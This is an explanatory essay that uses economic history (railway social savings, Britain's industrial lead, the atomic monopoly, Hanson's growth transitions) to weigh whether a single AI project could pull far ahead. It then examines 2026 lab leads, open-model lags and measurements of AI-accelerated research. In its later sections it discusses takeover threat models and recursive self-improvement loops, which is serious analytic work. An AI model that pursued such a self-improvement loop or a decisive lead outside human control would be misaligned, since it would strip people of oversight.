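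The social saving of a technology is the extra amount a society would have to spend to do the same things without it. Suppose a district sends 1,000 tons of grain to market by rail at 2 euros a ton, and carts would cost 10 euros a ton. The social saving is 8,000 euros.

Robert Fogel, the economic historian who devised the measure in the early 1960s, applied it to the American railways of 1890. Many historians thought railways had been decisive for growth because almost everyone used them. Fogel replied that widespread use was weak evidence, because a railway only slightly cheaper than a canal could take all of the canal's traffic while saving shippers almost nothing.

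*Social savings* (Leunig, 2010) reviews estimates of the social saving from railways. If wagons had been the only alternative, the saving would have exceeded a third of national income. With existing waterways also available, Fogel estimated that railways saved at most 4.7%, excluding passenger travel. He also worked out where engineers might have dug 37 more canals, totalling 5,000 miles, if nobody had built railways. Allowing for these canals, better roads and the loss of some remote farms reduced the estimated saving on farm shipments within regions to as little as 0.8%.

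Albert Fishlow's total for the same railways was about twice Fogel's. Estimates for other countries vary far more. Freight railways saved Britain about 4.1% of national income in 1865, while estimates for Mexico and Brazil, which had few canals, run from about 20% to 40%. Much of the difference is probably due to what the railways replaced. Likewise, a firm's breakthrough is worth less to customers who have a good alternative.

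Social saving overstates the gain in one respect, because it assumes that people would have shipped just as much at the higher price. If the grain district always spent 2,000 euros on transport, it would have sent only 200 tons by cart. Its gain from the railway, measured by the area under the demand curve, would then be about 3,200 euros instead of 8,000. For British rail passengers in 1865, Leunig calculates that the social saving was 4.5 times the true benefit. McClelland (1968), in *Railroads, American Growth, and the New Economic History*, objected more broadly that such figures are not directly related to what they are supposed to measure. He complained, among other things, that Fogel used prices instead of costs. If a railway cuts its charges but not its costs, shippers gain only what the railway loses.

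Social saving also leaves out the effects of cheap transport on the rest of the economy. The economic historian Paul David suggested in 1969 that the full benefit could be ten times the social saving if better transport let factories grow and cut their costs, though he gave no examples. Hornbeck and Rotemberg (2024), in *Growth Off the Rails*, measured a related effect with census data on American manufacturing. On average, factories spent about 80 cents on materials, labour and capital for each dollar of revenue, which suggests that they were producing less than was efficient. When railways made customers and materials easier to reach, factories expanded, and each additional dollar of sales cost much less than a dollar to produce.

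One estimate is that the American economy of 1890 would have been 5.5% less productive without railways, on top of a 2.7% loss from higher transport costs, a figure from one of Fogel's narrower calculations. If fewer immigrants had come as a result, the loss would have been 27%. Donaldson and Hornbeck estimated in *Railroads and American Economic Growth* that removing the railways would have cut the value of farmland by 64%, and that feasible new canals would have made up only 13% of the loss.

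Railway owners kept very little of this larger gain. Hornbeck and Rotemberg put the yearly return to society at 48% of the $8 billion invested. The railways collected 7% of that return, or about $270 million a year, shared among many companies. Most of the benefit went to factories and farms, and the railways could not charge for it.

Ford provides a comparable figure for a single firm. Between 1909 and 1916 it introduced the moving production line and cut the price of its Model T from $960 to $360. It sold 577,036 in 1916. After adjusting for inflation, Leunig calculates a social saving of $453 million, about 1% of American output. This overstates the benefit because many buyers would not have paid the old price. The calculation uses the fall in price, so all of the gain it counts went to buyers. Ford's profit in the year to July 1916 was about $60 million.

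### The slow pay-off of electric motors

Electricity took about 40 years to have its main effect on American productivity. David (1990) reports that in 1899, almost two decades after the first public power stations opened, electric motors supplied less than 5% of the power that drove American factory machinery. Their share reached half roughly two decades later.

The delay came from the design of factories. In a steam-powered factory, according to HNN, a history website, one huge engine drove every machine through a system of belts, so owners built several floors around it. Replacing that engine with one large electric motor saved little. Owners saved more when they put a small motor on each machine and could arrange the machines in the order of the work, often on a single floor. That required new buildings and new ways of working. *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*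 (David and Wright, 1999) traces the sharp rise in American manufacturing productivity after the First World War to this new kind of factory. Productivity growth sped up in 13 of the 14 main branches of manufacturing. Any factory owner could buy the motors, so the gains were not concentrated in one firm.

### How long Britain stayed ahead

A country usually keeps more of the gain from its inventions than a firm does, because much of the gain that escapes the firm goes to others in the same country. Britain was the first country to industrialise, so it is the natural test of how large a national lead can become. The economic historian Paul Bairoch estimated Britain's share of world manufacturing at 1.9% in 1750, 19.9% in 1860 and 22.9% at its peak in 1880. By 1900 the share had fallen to 18.5%, and the United States had 23.6%. The textbook table in Macmillan's *The Industrial Revolution and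 the Global Divide* matches his estimates.

Britain's share of total world output, including farming and services, was much smaller. Wikipedia's *List of countries by largest historical GDP* gives 5.2% for 1820, 9.1% for 1870 and 8.3% for 1913, matching the figures of the economic historian Angus Maddison. In 1870 Britain had about 2.5% of the world's people, who produced about four times as much per person as people elsewhere. To account for half of world output, they would have had to produce 39 times as much.

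Bairoch also estimated industrial output per person, on a scale where Britain in 1900 is 100. Britain was at 25 in 1830, 64 in 1860 and 87 in 1880. One can work out how long each follower took to reach these levels from the figures that Macmillan reprints, assuming steady growth between the dates in the data.

| Follower | Years to reach Britain's 1830 level | Years to reach Britain's 1860 level | Years to reach Britain's 1880 level |
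|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 36 | 37 | 25 |
| Belgium | 25 | 44 | 33 |
| Germany | 50 | 45 | More than 33 |
| France | 43 | More than 53 | More than 33 |

These leads lasted decades, whereas the firms Mansfield studied typically had a year or so before rivals knew how a product worked. Even so, Britain's lead did not keep growing. In 1860 its industrial output per person was a little over twice Belgium's and three times America's, but by 1913 the United States had passed it. Works in Progress' *The Decline and Fall of Britain* reports that American industrial workers were 50% more productive than British ones in 1870 and twice as productive by the eve of the First World War. Britain still had the higher GDP per person in 1870, according to Broadberry and Fukao in *The Cambridge Economic History of the Modern World*, partly because so many Americans worked on farms.

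Britain tried to protect its lead by banning skilled workers from emigrating until 1824 and restricting machinery exports until 1843. Neither policy worked well. Samuel Slater, who had learned cotton spinning in a Derbyshire mill, memorized the design of the machines, left for America in 1789 and helped build a mill in Rhode Island. William Cockerill, a Lancashire mechanic, was building textile machines in what is now Belgium by about 1800. Trade later spread the technology faster, because British manufacturers wanted to sell machines abroad and British investors financed foreign railways, including many in America.

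Followers also needed people who could use what they imported. Maddison's *The World Economy* (2001) describes how Japan prepared for this while almost closed to Europeans. Its government lifted a ban on European books in 1720. In 1771 two Japanese doctors watched a dissection and found that a Dutch anatomy text matched the organs, unlike a Chinese one. Translations of Dutch books then became influential, and about 40% of men could read. After a new government took power in 1868, Japan industrialised quickly by copying Western methods. China and India did not, and China's share of world manufacturing fell from 33.3% in 1800 to 6.2% in 1900. A lead can therefore last far longer against some followers than others, but Britain's position depended on the fastest followers.

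### The American share after 1945

The United States came out of the Second World War with roughly 6% of the world's people and a larger share of the world economy than Britain had ever held. It accounted for about 27% of world output and 22% of world trade, according to The Wire's *Who Was Most Dominant in World Trade*. Bairoch put its share of world manufacturing at about 45% in 1953.

This share was partly due to the war, which had wrecked factories in Japan, Germany and much of the rest of Europe. As those countries rebuilt, the American share of manufacturing fell to about 32% by 1980. The American government sped this up because it wanted strong allies against the Soviet Union. It paid for European managers and engineers to tour American factories and opened the American market to its allies' goods. A project that cared only about its own position would presumably not help its rivals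 this way.

No technological leader has matched the share of world output that the most populous countries held before industrialisation. According to *Share of the World's GDP, 1CE*, China and India together produced about half of the world's output until the early nineteenth century because irrigated rice fed very large populations. No single country in these estimates produced more than half of world output, which is Forethought's threshold for outgrowing everyone else.

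### Four years as the only nuclear power

The power to overrule others might instead come from a weapon. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from July 1945 to August 1949. These weapons raised explosive energy by an amount that would have taken thousands of years at the earlier rate of progress. The project that built them cost about $2 billion, less than 1% of American output in 1945.

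The atomic monopoly gave the United States little control over its main rival. In 1946 the United States proposed to put atomic energy under an international agency, and the Soviet Union refused. Communist governments took full control of Eastern Europe in the following years. When Soviet forces blockaded West Berlin in 1948, the Americans and British flew in food and coal for almost a year. The United States also sent bombers to Britain, but they were not equipped to carry atomic bombs.

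The United States showed this restraint partly because it had few bombs. It had about nine in mid-1946 and about fifty in mid-1948, too few to be sure of defeating the Soviet Union, whose army could have overrun Western Europe. Most American leaders also did not want to start another war. The philosopher Bertrand Russell argued for threatening the Soviet Union with war unless it accepted international control of atomic weapons, but the American government did not adopt the idea.

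The lead was also shorter than American officials expected. In July 1949 their intelligence analysts thought the most likely date for a Soviet bomb was the middle of 1953, but the Soviets tested one the next month. Spies had helped, including Klaus Fuchs, a physicist on the American project, and the bomb closely copied the one dropped on Nagasaki.

The atomic bomb is the best modern case of one tightly run project making an enormous jump, and it is evidence against the idea that such a jump automatically gives control. It is weaker evidence about what a leader could do if it tried, because the United States never used its monopoly to demand submission. Yudkowsky's argument also relies on each advance helping its owner make the next one faster, which a bomb does not do.

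### European conquests

Small European forces overthrew much larger states. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 soldiers, and the Aztec capital fell two years later. Francisco Pizarro had 168 men when he captured the Inca ruler Atahualpa in 1532. The Spanish had steel weapons, horses, guns and ocean-going ships, and their opponents had none of these.

Technology only partly explains the Spanish conquests of Mexico and Peru. Tens of thousands of soldiers from Tlaxcala and other cities hostile to the Aztecs fought beside Cortés. Smallpox reached the Aztec capital in 1520 and killed its new ruler and a large part of the population. In Peru an epidemic, probably also smallpox, had killed an earlier ruler and set off a civil war that had just ended when Pizarro arrived.

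Where these conditions were missing, Europeans achieved much less with the same technology. In tropical Africa disease hindered the invaders, and Europeans controlled little of the interior before about 1880. Japan bought firearms from the Portuguese after 1543 and learned to make them. Maddison records that Japan's rulers, who knew of the Spanish conquest of the Philippines, expelled the Portuguese in 1639 as a political threat. The Portuguese could not force Japan to readmit them.

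Conquest can also give a country far more control over the world than its share of output would suggest. In the early twentieth century, Britain ruled about a quarter of the world's land but produced less than a tenth of world output. Forecasters who watch only economic shares could miss this route to dominance. Yet European conquest took some four centuries and left territory divided among several rival powers, none of which came to rule the rest.

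### Hanson's reading of the great transitions

Hanson (2000) looks further back, to the few times when the whole human economy began growing faster. *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* fits three periods of steady growth, based on hunting, farming and industry, to two million years of estimated world output. Output grew by a factor of a few hundred in each period, and roughly a hundred times faster than in the period before. If the pattern holds, a fourth period could begin within a century, with output doubling in days or weeks.

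In *History of Transition Inequality*, on Overcoming Bias, Hanson argued that the first groups to enter each period have gained a smaller advantage each time. All people now alive may descend from groups of a few thousand, and later waves of migrants out of Africa seem to have replaced earlier ones almost completely. Farmers gained less, because local people learned the new methods fast enough to survive. After farming reached Europe, Africa and Bali, invading farmers made up perhaps 20% to 50% of the population's ancestry. Western Europe had about 18% of the world's people in 1500, and Hanson doubted that more than half of people today descend from those Western Europeans, which would be less than a threefold gain.

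The farming estimate now looks low for some places. Ancient DNA has since shown that most of the ancestry of central Europe's first farmers came from what is now Turkey. Farming also spread very slowly. Graeber and Wengrow's *How to Change the Course of Human History* stresses that early farming sometimes failed, and that farming populations then collapsed while foraging populations did not. People in several parts of the world, including China and Mexico, began farming independently.

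How unequal the gains from industry look depends on the measure. A reader of Hanson's post objected that we should worry about inequality in power, which counts of descendants do not measure. Western Europe and the countries its emigrants settled, such as the United States and Australia, raised their share of world output from under a fifth in 1500 to more than half in 1913. This is also about a threefold gain, but it came with military control over most of the world.

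In *AI Risk Again*, on Overcoming Bias, Hanson accepted that each of the three transitions probably began with a single underlying innovation, but wrote that large parts of the existing world then grew together, without one tiny part suddenly wiping out the rest. Critics reply that these transitions are examples of small groups taking over. A few thousand people in Africa gave rise to everyone alive, the farming that began among at most about a million people in the Near East displaced most hunting and gathering, and a few million people in Britain started an industrial economy that spread across the world. But farming and industry spread much further than the descendants of the people who invented them.

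### How much three or four cases can bear

Hanson's pattern of shrinking advantages rests on three transitions, or four if one includes his earlier example, the rise of many-celled life. If the size of an advantage were unrelated to the order of events, three cases would still line up from largest to smallest one time in six, and four would do so one time in 24. But the fourth case is doubtful because, as another reader pointed out, many-celled organisms dominate only if one ignores microbes.

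The number of transitions is open to dispute. According to *Hyperbolic growth*, an essay on the same history, world output took 1,000 years to double after the year 0, and later doublings took 600, 200, 100 and 40 years, falling to about 15 by 1975. The essay interprets this as one long acceleration followed by a recent slowdown, which would leave no separate transitions to compare. The data cannot easily settle the question because the figures for ancient times are largely guesses. In the discussion of *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity*, a researcher who had built a detailed statistical model of the data said they were so bad that advanced mathematics may offer no more insight than argument in words.

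A rough calculation shows that the past cases can do little to settle the dispute. Suppose the chance of a small group taking over in any great transition is either 1%, the top of Hanson's range for AI, or 10%, the bottom of the range he ascribed to Yudkowsky. If none of the three past transitions counts as a takeover, the probability of that record is 97% on Hanson's figure and 73% on Yudkowsky's, which favours Hanson only slightly. If the origin of humans counts as one, the record is about eight times as likely on Yudkowsky's figure as on Hanson's.

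The result therefore depends on how one classifies a single event, early humans' replacement of their relatives. Early humans lived in many separate bands without common control, so they were not a project, and the replacement took tens of thousands of years. But the Neanderthals of Europe, who could perhaps copy a better spear but not a better brain, did disappear about 40,000 years ago, leaving roughly 2% of the DNA of people now living outside Africa.

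## What AI research and the AI market show so far

The great transitions are too few to settle the dispute, but AI has a growing record of published papers, training experiments and competing products. On a podcast with the writer Sam Harris, Yudkowsky asked what could change Hanson's mind before the world ended. In March 2018 Hanson answered that he would be persuaded if citations were spread unusually unevenly among recent papers in machine learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn from data. Bigger advances collect more citations, so a field that advances in a few big steps should have more unequal citations than other fields.

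### Hanson's citation test

Raw citation counts are a poor way to compare fields, because some fields cite much more than others. Radicchi, Fortunato and Castellano (2008) found in *Universality of citation distributions* that an article with 100 citations was about 50 times as common in developmental biology as in aerospace engineering. When they divided each article's citations by the average for its field and year, the distributions for all 14 fields were nearly identical. On this scale, an aerospace article with 20 citations (3.5 times its field's average) ranks above a developmental biology article with 100 (2.6 times). The shared distribution is a lognormal with σ = 1.14, which gives the top 1% of articles about 12% of the citations. Cybernetics, the only computing field in the sample, fitted it well.

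The curve is less universal than Hanson assumed. Waltman, van Eck and van Raan (2011), in *Universality of citation distributions revisited*, repeated the work with 184 fields. If every field had the same curve, about 10% of each field's articles would belong to the top 10% overall. The actual share was 7% in crystallography and 14% in research on paper and wood. It was below 9% or above 11% in 55 fields, compared with about 13 expected by chance. Fields differed far more when the study counted citations over three years after publication instead of ten, so the test works worst on recent papers.

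No published study seems to have run the test as Hanson described it, but several come close. *Has ACL Lost Its Crown?* (Ma, Yao and colleagues, 2025) covers 60,406 papers from seven AI conferences held between 2014 and 2024. It measures how unequally citations are spread using the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when all papers have equal citations and approaches 1 when one paper has them all. The coefficient stayed between 0.6 and 0.8, with no steady rise. The common curve, a lognormal with σ = 1.14, has a Gini coefficient of 0.58, so citations to AI papers look somewhat more unequal.

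That excess may be a long-standing feature of computer science and not a sign of sudden leaps in AI. *The skewness of computer science* (2009) reported coefficients of 0.73 for journal articles and 0.88 for conference papers, before modern machine learning took off. *Article's Scientific Prestige* (2022), which covers papers from 1990 to 2015, found long citation tails in computer science as well as in engineering and the sciences. *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) analysed 106,622 papers up to 2024, but compared branches of AI only with one another.

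The most-cited papers fit Hanson's expectation less well. *Nature* ranked the most-cited papers of the twenty-first century in 2025, and a paper on image recognition by four Microsoft researchers came first, with between 103,756 and 254,074 citations depending on the database, according to Slashdot's *The Most-Cited Papers of the Twenty-First Century*. Four of the top ten papers were about AI. The Microsoft paper has roughly 450 to 1,100 times as many citations as the average paper at ICLR, which has 230, the highest average of the seven conferences. On the common curve, the best of a million papers would typically have about 120 times the average. The comparison is rough, partly because the Microsoft paper dates from 2016 and has had longer than most to collect citations. Many fields also have a few papers with more citations than any lognormal curve would predict. The list favours methods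 and software that researchers use every day, and leaves out mRNA vaccines and gene editing.

A few days after proposing the test, Hanson cautioned that citations might depend on an advance's rank within its field rather than its size. A field with one enormous advance and 999 trivial ones would then have the same citation curve as a field with 1,000 nearly equal advances. Hanson thought this unlikely, but patent values are far more unequal than patent citations, which suggests that citations do understate the largest advances. He also asked whether patent values differ by topic. They do in French data, where values were much more unequal among electronics patents than among pharmaceutical patents.

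Readers of Overcoming Bias raised other objections. One argued that companies keep their most important software secret, and another that citation curves look alike because academics produce nearly all citations and cite in similar ways. Hanson replied that people who call recent progress lumpy point to published results, so published results are a fair test. A third reader suggested that citations would look normal until AI could improve itself, and then progress would explode. Hanson answered that anyone who offers AlphaGo Zero as evidence is already claiming that AI has passed some such threshold.

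### Chess, AlexNet and AlphaGo Zero

AI's best-known victories look less abrupt when measured against earlier progress. Deep Blue's defeat of the world chess champion in 1997 surprised the public, but it was not a large jump in the ratings that AI Impacts tracked. In the ImageNet contest, programs had five guesses to name the object in a photograph. The winner's error rate was 28.2% in 2010 and 25.8% in 2011. In 2012 AlexNet, a neural network built by three researchers in Toronto, cut it to 16.4%. At the earlier pace, that gain would have taken about four years, so AlexNet came about three years early. It still transformed the field, because other teams soon adopted the same approach. The paper that introduced it ranks eighth on *Nature*'s list, according to the University of Toronto's *Four papers authored by U of T scholars*.

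AlphaGo Zero, which Google's DeepMind announced in October 2017, learned Go only by playing against itself. After three days it could beat the version that had defeated Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, in 2016. Yudkowsky stressed that it had improved very quickly without any human knowledge of Go. He thought this undermined Hanson's view that a machine would have to repeat much of the work of human civilisation.

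DeepMind's own ratings show how large the step was in playing strength.

| Version | Date of announcement or best-known match | Rating | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan | October 2015 | 3,144 | |
| AlphaGo Lee | March 2016 | 3,739 | 595 |
| AlphaGo Master | January 2017 | 4,858 | 1,119 |
| AlphaGo Zero | October 2017 | 5,185 | 327 |

AlphaGo Zero made the smallest gain of the three, but it learned without human games, an advance that a rating does not measure. DeepMind's lead was also short. It published the method, and in May 2018 Facebook released a program based on it that beat top professionals in every game. AlphaGo Zero is good evidence that a machine can quickly pass human experts in a narrow task, but weak evidence that its maker can stay ahead.

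### Where the gains in efficiency came from

Hanson said that two big advances in a row would persuade him more than one. Besides AlphaGo Zero, the best candidate is the transformer, a neural network design that Google researchers published a few months earlier. Almost all language models now use it.

By one earlier estimate, a language model in 2023 needed 22,000 times less computation than one in 2012 to reach the same performance. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to trace this gain to particular ideas. They trained small transformers, replaced one modern component at a time with an older one, and measured how much more computation the model needed to reach the same score. Most components cut computation by less than a factor of two. All the changes together, including the transformer itself, cut it by a factor of only 7.9.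 Multiplying the separate savings gives 21.7, so the improvements partly overlapped.

The paper then compared transformers with the older LSTM design at a range of sizes, and the transformer's advantage grew with the amount of computation. At the scale of 2017, the transformer needed about 77 times less computation. Extending the trend to the scale of 2023 gives the figures below. Because the gains multiply, the last column compares their logarithms.

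| Source of the gain, 2012–2023 | Factor saved | Share of the total gain |
|---|---|---|
| Switch from LSTM to transformer | 352 | 72% |
| Better balance between model size and training data | 3.7 | 16% |
| All other improvements counted | 2.6 | 12% |
| Total | 3,360 | 100% |

This is the strongest evidence that AI progress has been lumpy, since a single idea supplied most of the measured gain. But the figures depend on a long extrapolation. The largest transformer in the experiments had 29 million parameters, the adjustable numbers a network learns, and the fitted trend starts at about a millionth of the computation used in 2023. The total also falls short of 22,000 by a factor of 6.5. Better data or many small improvements could explain that gap. If small improvements explained all of it, the transformer's share would fall to about 59%.

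Performance improved more smoothly than the table suggests, because the transformer's benefits arrived as companies bought more computing power. Computation grew by about seven powers of ten over the decade. The transformer's factor of 352 is about two and a half powers of ten, or roughly a quarter of the combined growth. Google also did not keep the gain to itself, because it published the design and OpenAI built its first GPT model on it the following year.

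Because progress depends on computing power, a leader can have an advantage without keeping its methods secret. Some algorithms save the same proportion of computation at every scale, while others save more as the scale grows. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) points out that the second kind may bring much larger gains to projects with larger budgets. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that efficiency at small scale may have improved only about 20-fold, less than the 32-fold improvement in hardware over ten years. A small laboratory might overlook a valuable idea because the benefit looks modest until someone tests it on a large model.

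*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) accepts this finding but suggests that it may partly reflect growing computing budgets, which led researchers to look for algorithms suited to large scale. With a fixed budget, they might have found better ways to use small training runs. If the pattern does hold, a project relying on ideas alone would progress more slowly, because it could not exploit a sudden leap in algorithms until it had enough computing power.

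Gundlach and colleagues' study stops at 2023 and covers only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. In late 2026 OpenAI published its models' perplexity, a measure of how badly they predict text they have not seen. The blogger thezvi notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that perplexity hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. Progress in that period came mostly from later stages of training and from reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the switch to reasoning was equivalent to using ten times as much pretraining computation. Pretraining then improved greatly between GPT-5.2 and GPT-6.2.

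Reasoning also looks like a large idea that spread quickly. OpenAI showed its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024, and the Chinese company DeepSeek released a comparable one, R1, four months later. The research group Epoch AI found that the best models began improving almost twice as fast around April 2024, roughly when reasoning models appeared. Progress sped up, as it did with the jumps in superconductors and air speed, but several companies advanced together.

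### How far ahead the leading project is

Epoch AI combines dozens of tests into the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which OpenAI's GPT-5 of August 2025 scores 150. Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released on 9 November 2026, scored 174, beating the previous high of 169 set by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The best score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so the five-point gain equals about four months of progress. By 17 November Epoch AI had found that the new GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied with Fable 5.2, so Fable's public lead lasted about a week.

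A five-point lead is close to the margin of error. Epoch AI gives Google's Gemini 3 Pro a score of 154, with a likely range of 151.5 to 158.4. The number of months a lead represents also depends on the pace of progress. Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June, scored 161, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5*. Anthropic therefore gained 13 points in five months, and at that pace a five-point lead equals only about two months.

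Other rankings show a similar race. PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that the testing company Artificial Analysis gave Fable 5.2 a score of 65, which moved it past Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. But it leads only at its most expensive setting. At the next setting down, the top models tie at 62, and OpenAI's models reach most levels of performance at a much lower price, according to thezvi's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. Customers who can choose among near-equal models can bargain, so a close race also limits the share of the gain that any one company keeps.

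In Forethought's example, a company trying to outgrow the rest of the world would have to double its machines and factories every month if it had a nine-month lead, or every two weeks if it had a four-month lead.

### How far behind the followers are

Makers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are the easiest followers to measure. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) calculated how many days these models took to match scores that closed models had reached earlier. The table compares those figures for 3 December 2026 with other estimates.

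| Follower | Time behind the leading models | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open Chinese model | 93 days | Raschka |
| Amazon Ergo, an open American model | 177 days | Raschka |
| Best open models since January 2026 | 4 months on average | Epoch AI |
| Open models, tests with published questions | 4–6 months | *How far behind are open models?* |
| Open models, tests with secret questions | 8–10 months | *How far behind are open models?* |
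| Chinese models since 2023 | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 | Epoch AI |

Developers can train their models on published questions, or on similar ones, and so appear to have caught up when they have not. The table's estimates based on secret questions are therefore probably the better guide to how far behind the followers are.

Open models have caught up with leading models much faster than they did at first. By the research firm SemiAnalysis's measure, they took 16 months to match GPT-3.5 Turbo, which OpenAI released in March 2023, but seven months to match GPT-4o, released in May 2024. Epoch AI earlier put the lag at three months, but its publication *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes the gap as a little wider than in October 2025.

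Policy is now part of what holds followers back. American rules have cut off much of the computing power that Chinese companies used to rent elsewhere in Asia. Leading laboratories are also making it harder for rivals to train on their models' answers. The Tom's Hardware article *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind. Every model that has led Epoch AI's index since 2023 is American, though the lead has passed between companies. The American lead in AI has so far been longer and steadier than any single company's, much as Britain's industrial lead outlasted those of its inventors.

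Leads could lengthen if discoveries stop spreading. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) models followers that use less computation but catch up because everyone benefits from better chips and algorithms. Secret algorithms, private data or methods that work only with one company's systems would slow that process considerably. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) describes one such advantage, which is that companies that run their own popular models may be able to keep training them on users' feedback. Followers in the first paper's model still catch up eventually as long as some progress is shared, but a project that could exploit its lead quickly might not need to stay ahead for long.

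### Computing power, revenue and market value

The most advanced AI needs so much computing power that only a few companies can supply it. According to Epoch AI, capital spending by the hyperscalers, the companies that run the largest data centres, has quadrupled since OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. But these companies compete with one another and rent computing power to rival laboratories.

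In August 2026 SemiAnalysis put Anthropic's annualised revenue (a recent month's revenue scaled up to a year) at more than $65 billion. That equals about 0.2% of American GDP, less than a tenth of the figure for Amazon. Anthropic's value added is smaller, because it spends much of its revenue on computing power from other companies.

Anthropic's growth is more remarkable than its size. Its annualised revenue was about $1 billion at the start of 2025, then doubled roughly every three months for a year and a half. Relative to GDP, its revenue has risen about sixtyfold in under two years, while a similar rise took Amazon more than two decades. Eight more doublings would bring it to half of American GDP, which would take about two years at the same pace. Nothing in the history of large companies suggests that such a pace can last, and the revenue would have to come out of other companies' budgets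 or from a much larger economy.

The largest rewards so far have gone to Nvidia, a supplier that designs most of the chips used to train AI. It sold about $216 billion of products in the year to January 2026, equal to 0.7% of American GDP, and investors have valued it at about 20 times those sales. Nvidia sells to nearly all the competing laboratories, so its success does not put any one of them ahead.

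### Models that nobody outside has seen

Public rankings compare only the models that companies choose to release. Tech Jacks Solutions' *What Epoch AI's 4-Month Capability Gap Means* reports Epoch AI's warning that closed laboratories keep their best models out of the public comparison, so open models may be further behind than they appear. OpenAI's perplexity figures also show a gap between GPT-6.2 and an unreleased internal model. OpenAI limits access to GPT-6 Cyber, which found 81 serious, previously unknown flaws in the Firefox browser, to approved security customers.

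Outsiders have had some access to unpublished evidence. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, assessed Anthropic's progress in October 2026. According to Globaia, METR's estimate of the company's trend on the capabilities index was higher than the one Anthropic had published, mainly because METR included newer, unreleased models. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could speed up other developers. METR said that the public had to rely on METR's judgement far more than would be ideal.

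Public releases still put some limit on how large past secret leads could have been. If a laboratory had been a year ahead in private, its next public model would normally have beaten its rivals' models by about a year's progress. Fable 5.2's margin was five points, and OpenAI matched it so quickly that it must have been training a comparable model at the same time. This check fails if a company keeps its best tools for itself, like Hanson's UberTool, because its lead would not appear in any ranking.

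## Which historical regularities carry over to machine intelligence

Competition between AI laboratories has so far resembled competition in other young industries, with followers a few months behind and customers free to switch. Hanson expects such patterns to continue, but Yudkowsky thinks they may end once machines do the research. The steps by which a big advance could lead to a dominant project have different causes, and AI changes some of these causes far more than others.

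### Research that speeds itself up

A project could make a very large advance without one large idea if each ordinary improvement helped it find the next one faster. *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) splits this loop into stages. Better AI supplies more research labour, more labour raises total research effort (which also depends on computing power), and more effort produces better AI.

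The strength of the loop is the product of the strengths of its stages. Suppose, with invented figures, that AI that is 1% better does 1.5% more research work, that 1% more work adds 0.6% to total effort, and that 1% more effort makes AI 0.8% better. A 1% improvement then leads to another of 0.72% (1.5 × 0.6 × 0.8), which leads to one of 0.52%, and so on. The improvements shrink toward zero and add up to about 3.6%, more than three times the first one. If 1% more work instead added 0.9% to total effort, the product would be 1.08, so each improvement would lead to a larger one and progress would keep speeding up even with a fixed stock of chips.

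Bostrom makes a similar argument in *Superintelligence*. He models the speed of progress as the effort and skill that go into improving a system, divided by the difficulty of improving it further. Once the system itself supplies most of the effort, each improvement increases the effort and skill available for the next. He thought progress from roughly human ability to far beyond it would probably be explosive.

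Yudkowsky doubts that a self-improvement loop is necessary. After AlphaGo Zero, he wrote that "you don't even need self-improvement to get things that look like FOOM" (quoted on Overcoming Bias). A good enough design with enough computation might pass human experts in many subjects as quickly as AlphaGo Zero did in Go.

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher formerly at OpenAI, accepts that AI will speed up its own development but expects the change to be gradual and publicly visible. In his 2018 essay *Takeoff speeds*, he argued that somebody will build a system that is fairly good at improving AI before anybody builds an extremely good one, because many people are trying and even a fairly good one would be profitable. He defines a takeoff as gradual if world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within one year. Doubling in four years still requires growth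 of about 19% a year, several times the fastest rate the world economy has ever reached.

Christiano and Yudkowsky found one question on which they gave different odds: whether an AI built before the contest would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Christiano put the chance below 8% and Yudkowsky at 16% or more. In July 2025 OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced a gold-level score. The result favours Yudkowsky's view of the speed of progress by about two to one. It gives less support to the idea that one project will reach such advances alone, since the two announcements came within days of each other.

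### What the laboratories measured in 2026

Several laboratories have tried to measure how much AI speeds up their own research, and their results disagree. The most detailed outside examination is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR spent 11 weeks with the company's internal data, according to Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* ("RSI" stands for recursive self-improvement, AI that helps build better AI). METR estimates that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier. The company's test scores begin to climb about twice as steeply around October 2025. METR ruled out extra computing power as the cause and attributed about 80% of the speed-up to Anthropic's use of its own AI. Without it, progress would have been about 1.2 times as fast as before.

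The estimate surprised some specialists, including the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, according to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Adding recent internal models raised an earlier estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. Outsiders cannot check the 80% figure because Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind it.

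By contrast, Google DeepMind's safety report *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), from the same season, found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research, although AI now does some parts of the work. According to the Russian article *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ. Собственный отчёт компании не видит ускорения* (2026), DeepMind questioned 12 senior managers and specialists. AI wrote more than 75% of the company's working code, but staff handed only 11.9% of code changes over entirely to agents in September, up from 7.5% in April. An internal index of 92 tests rose by 0.118 a month after the start of April, compared with 0.091 a month before, but the difference could be due to chance.

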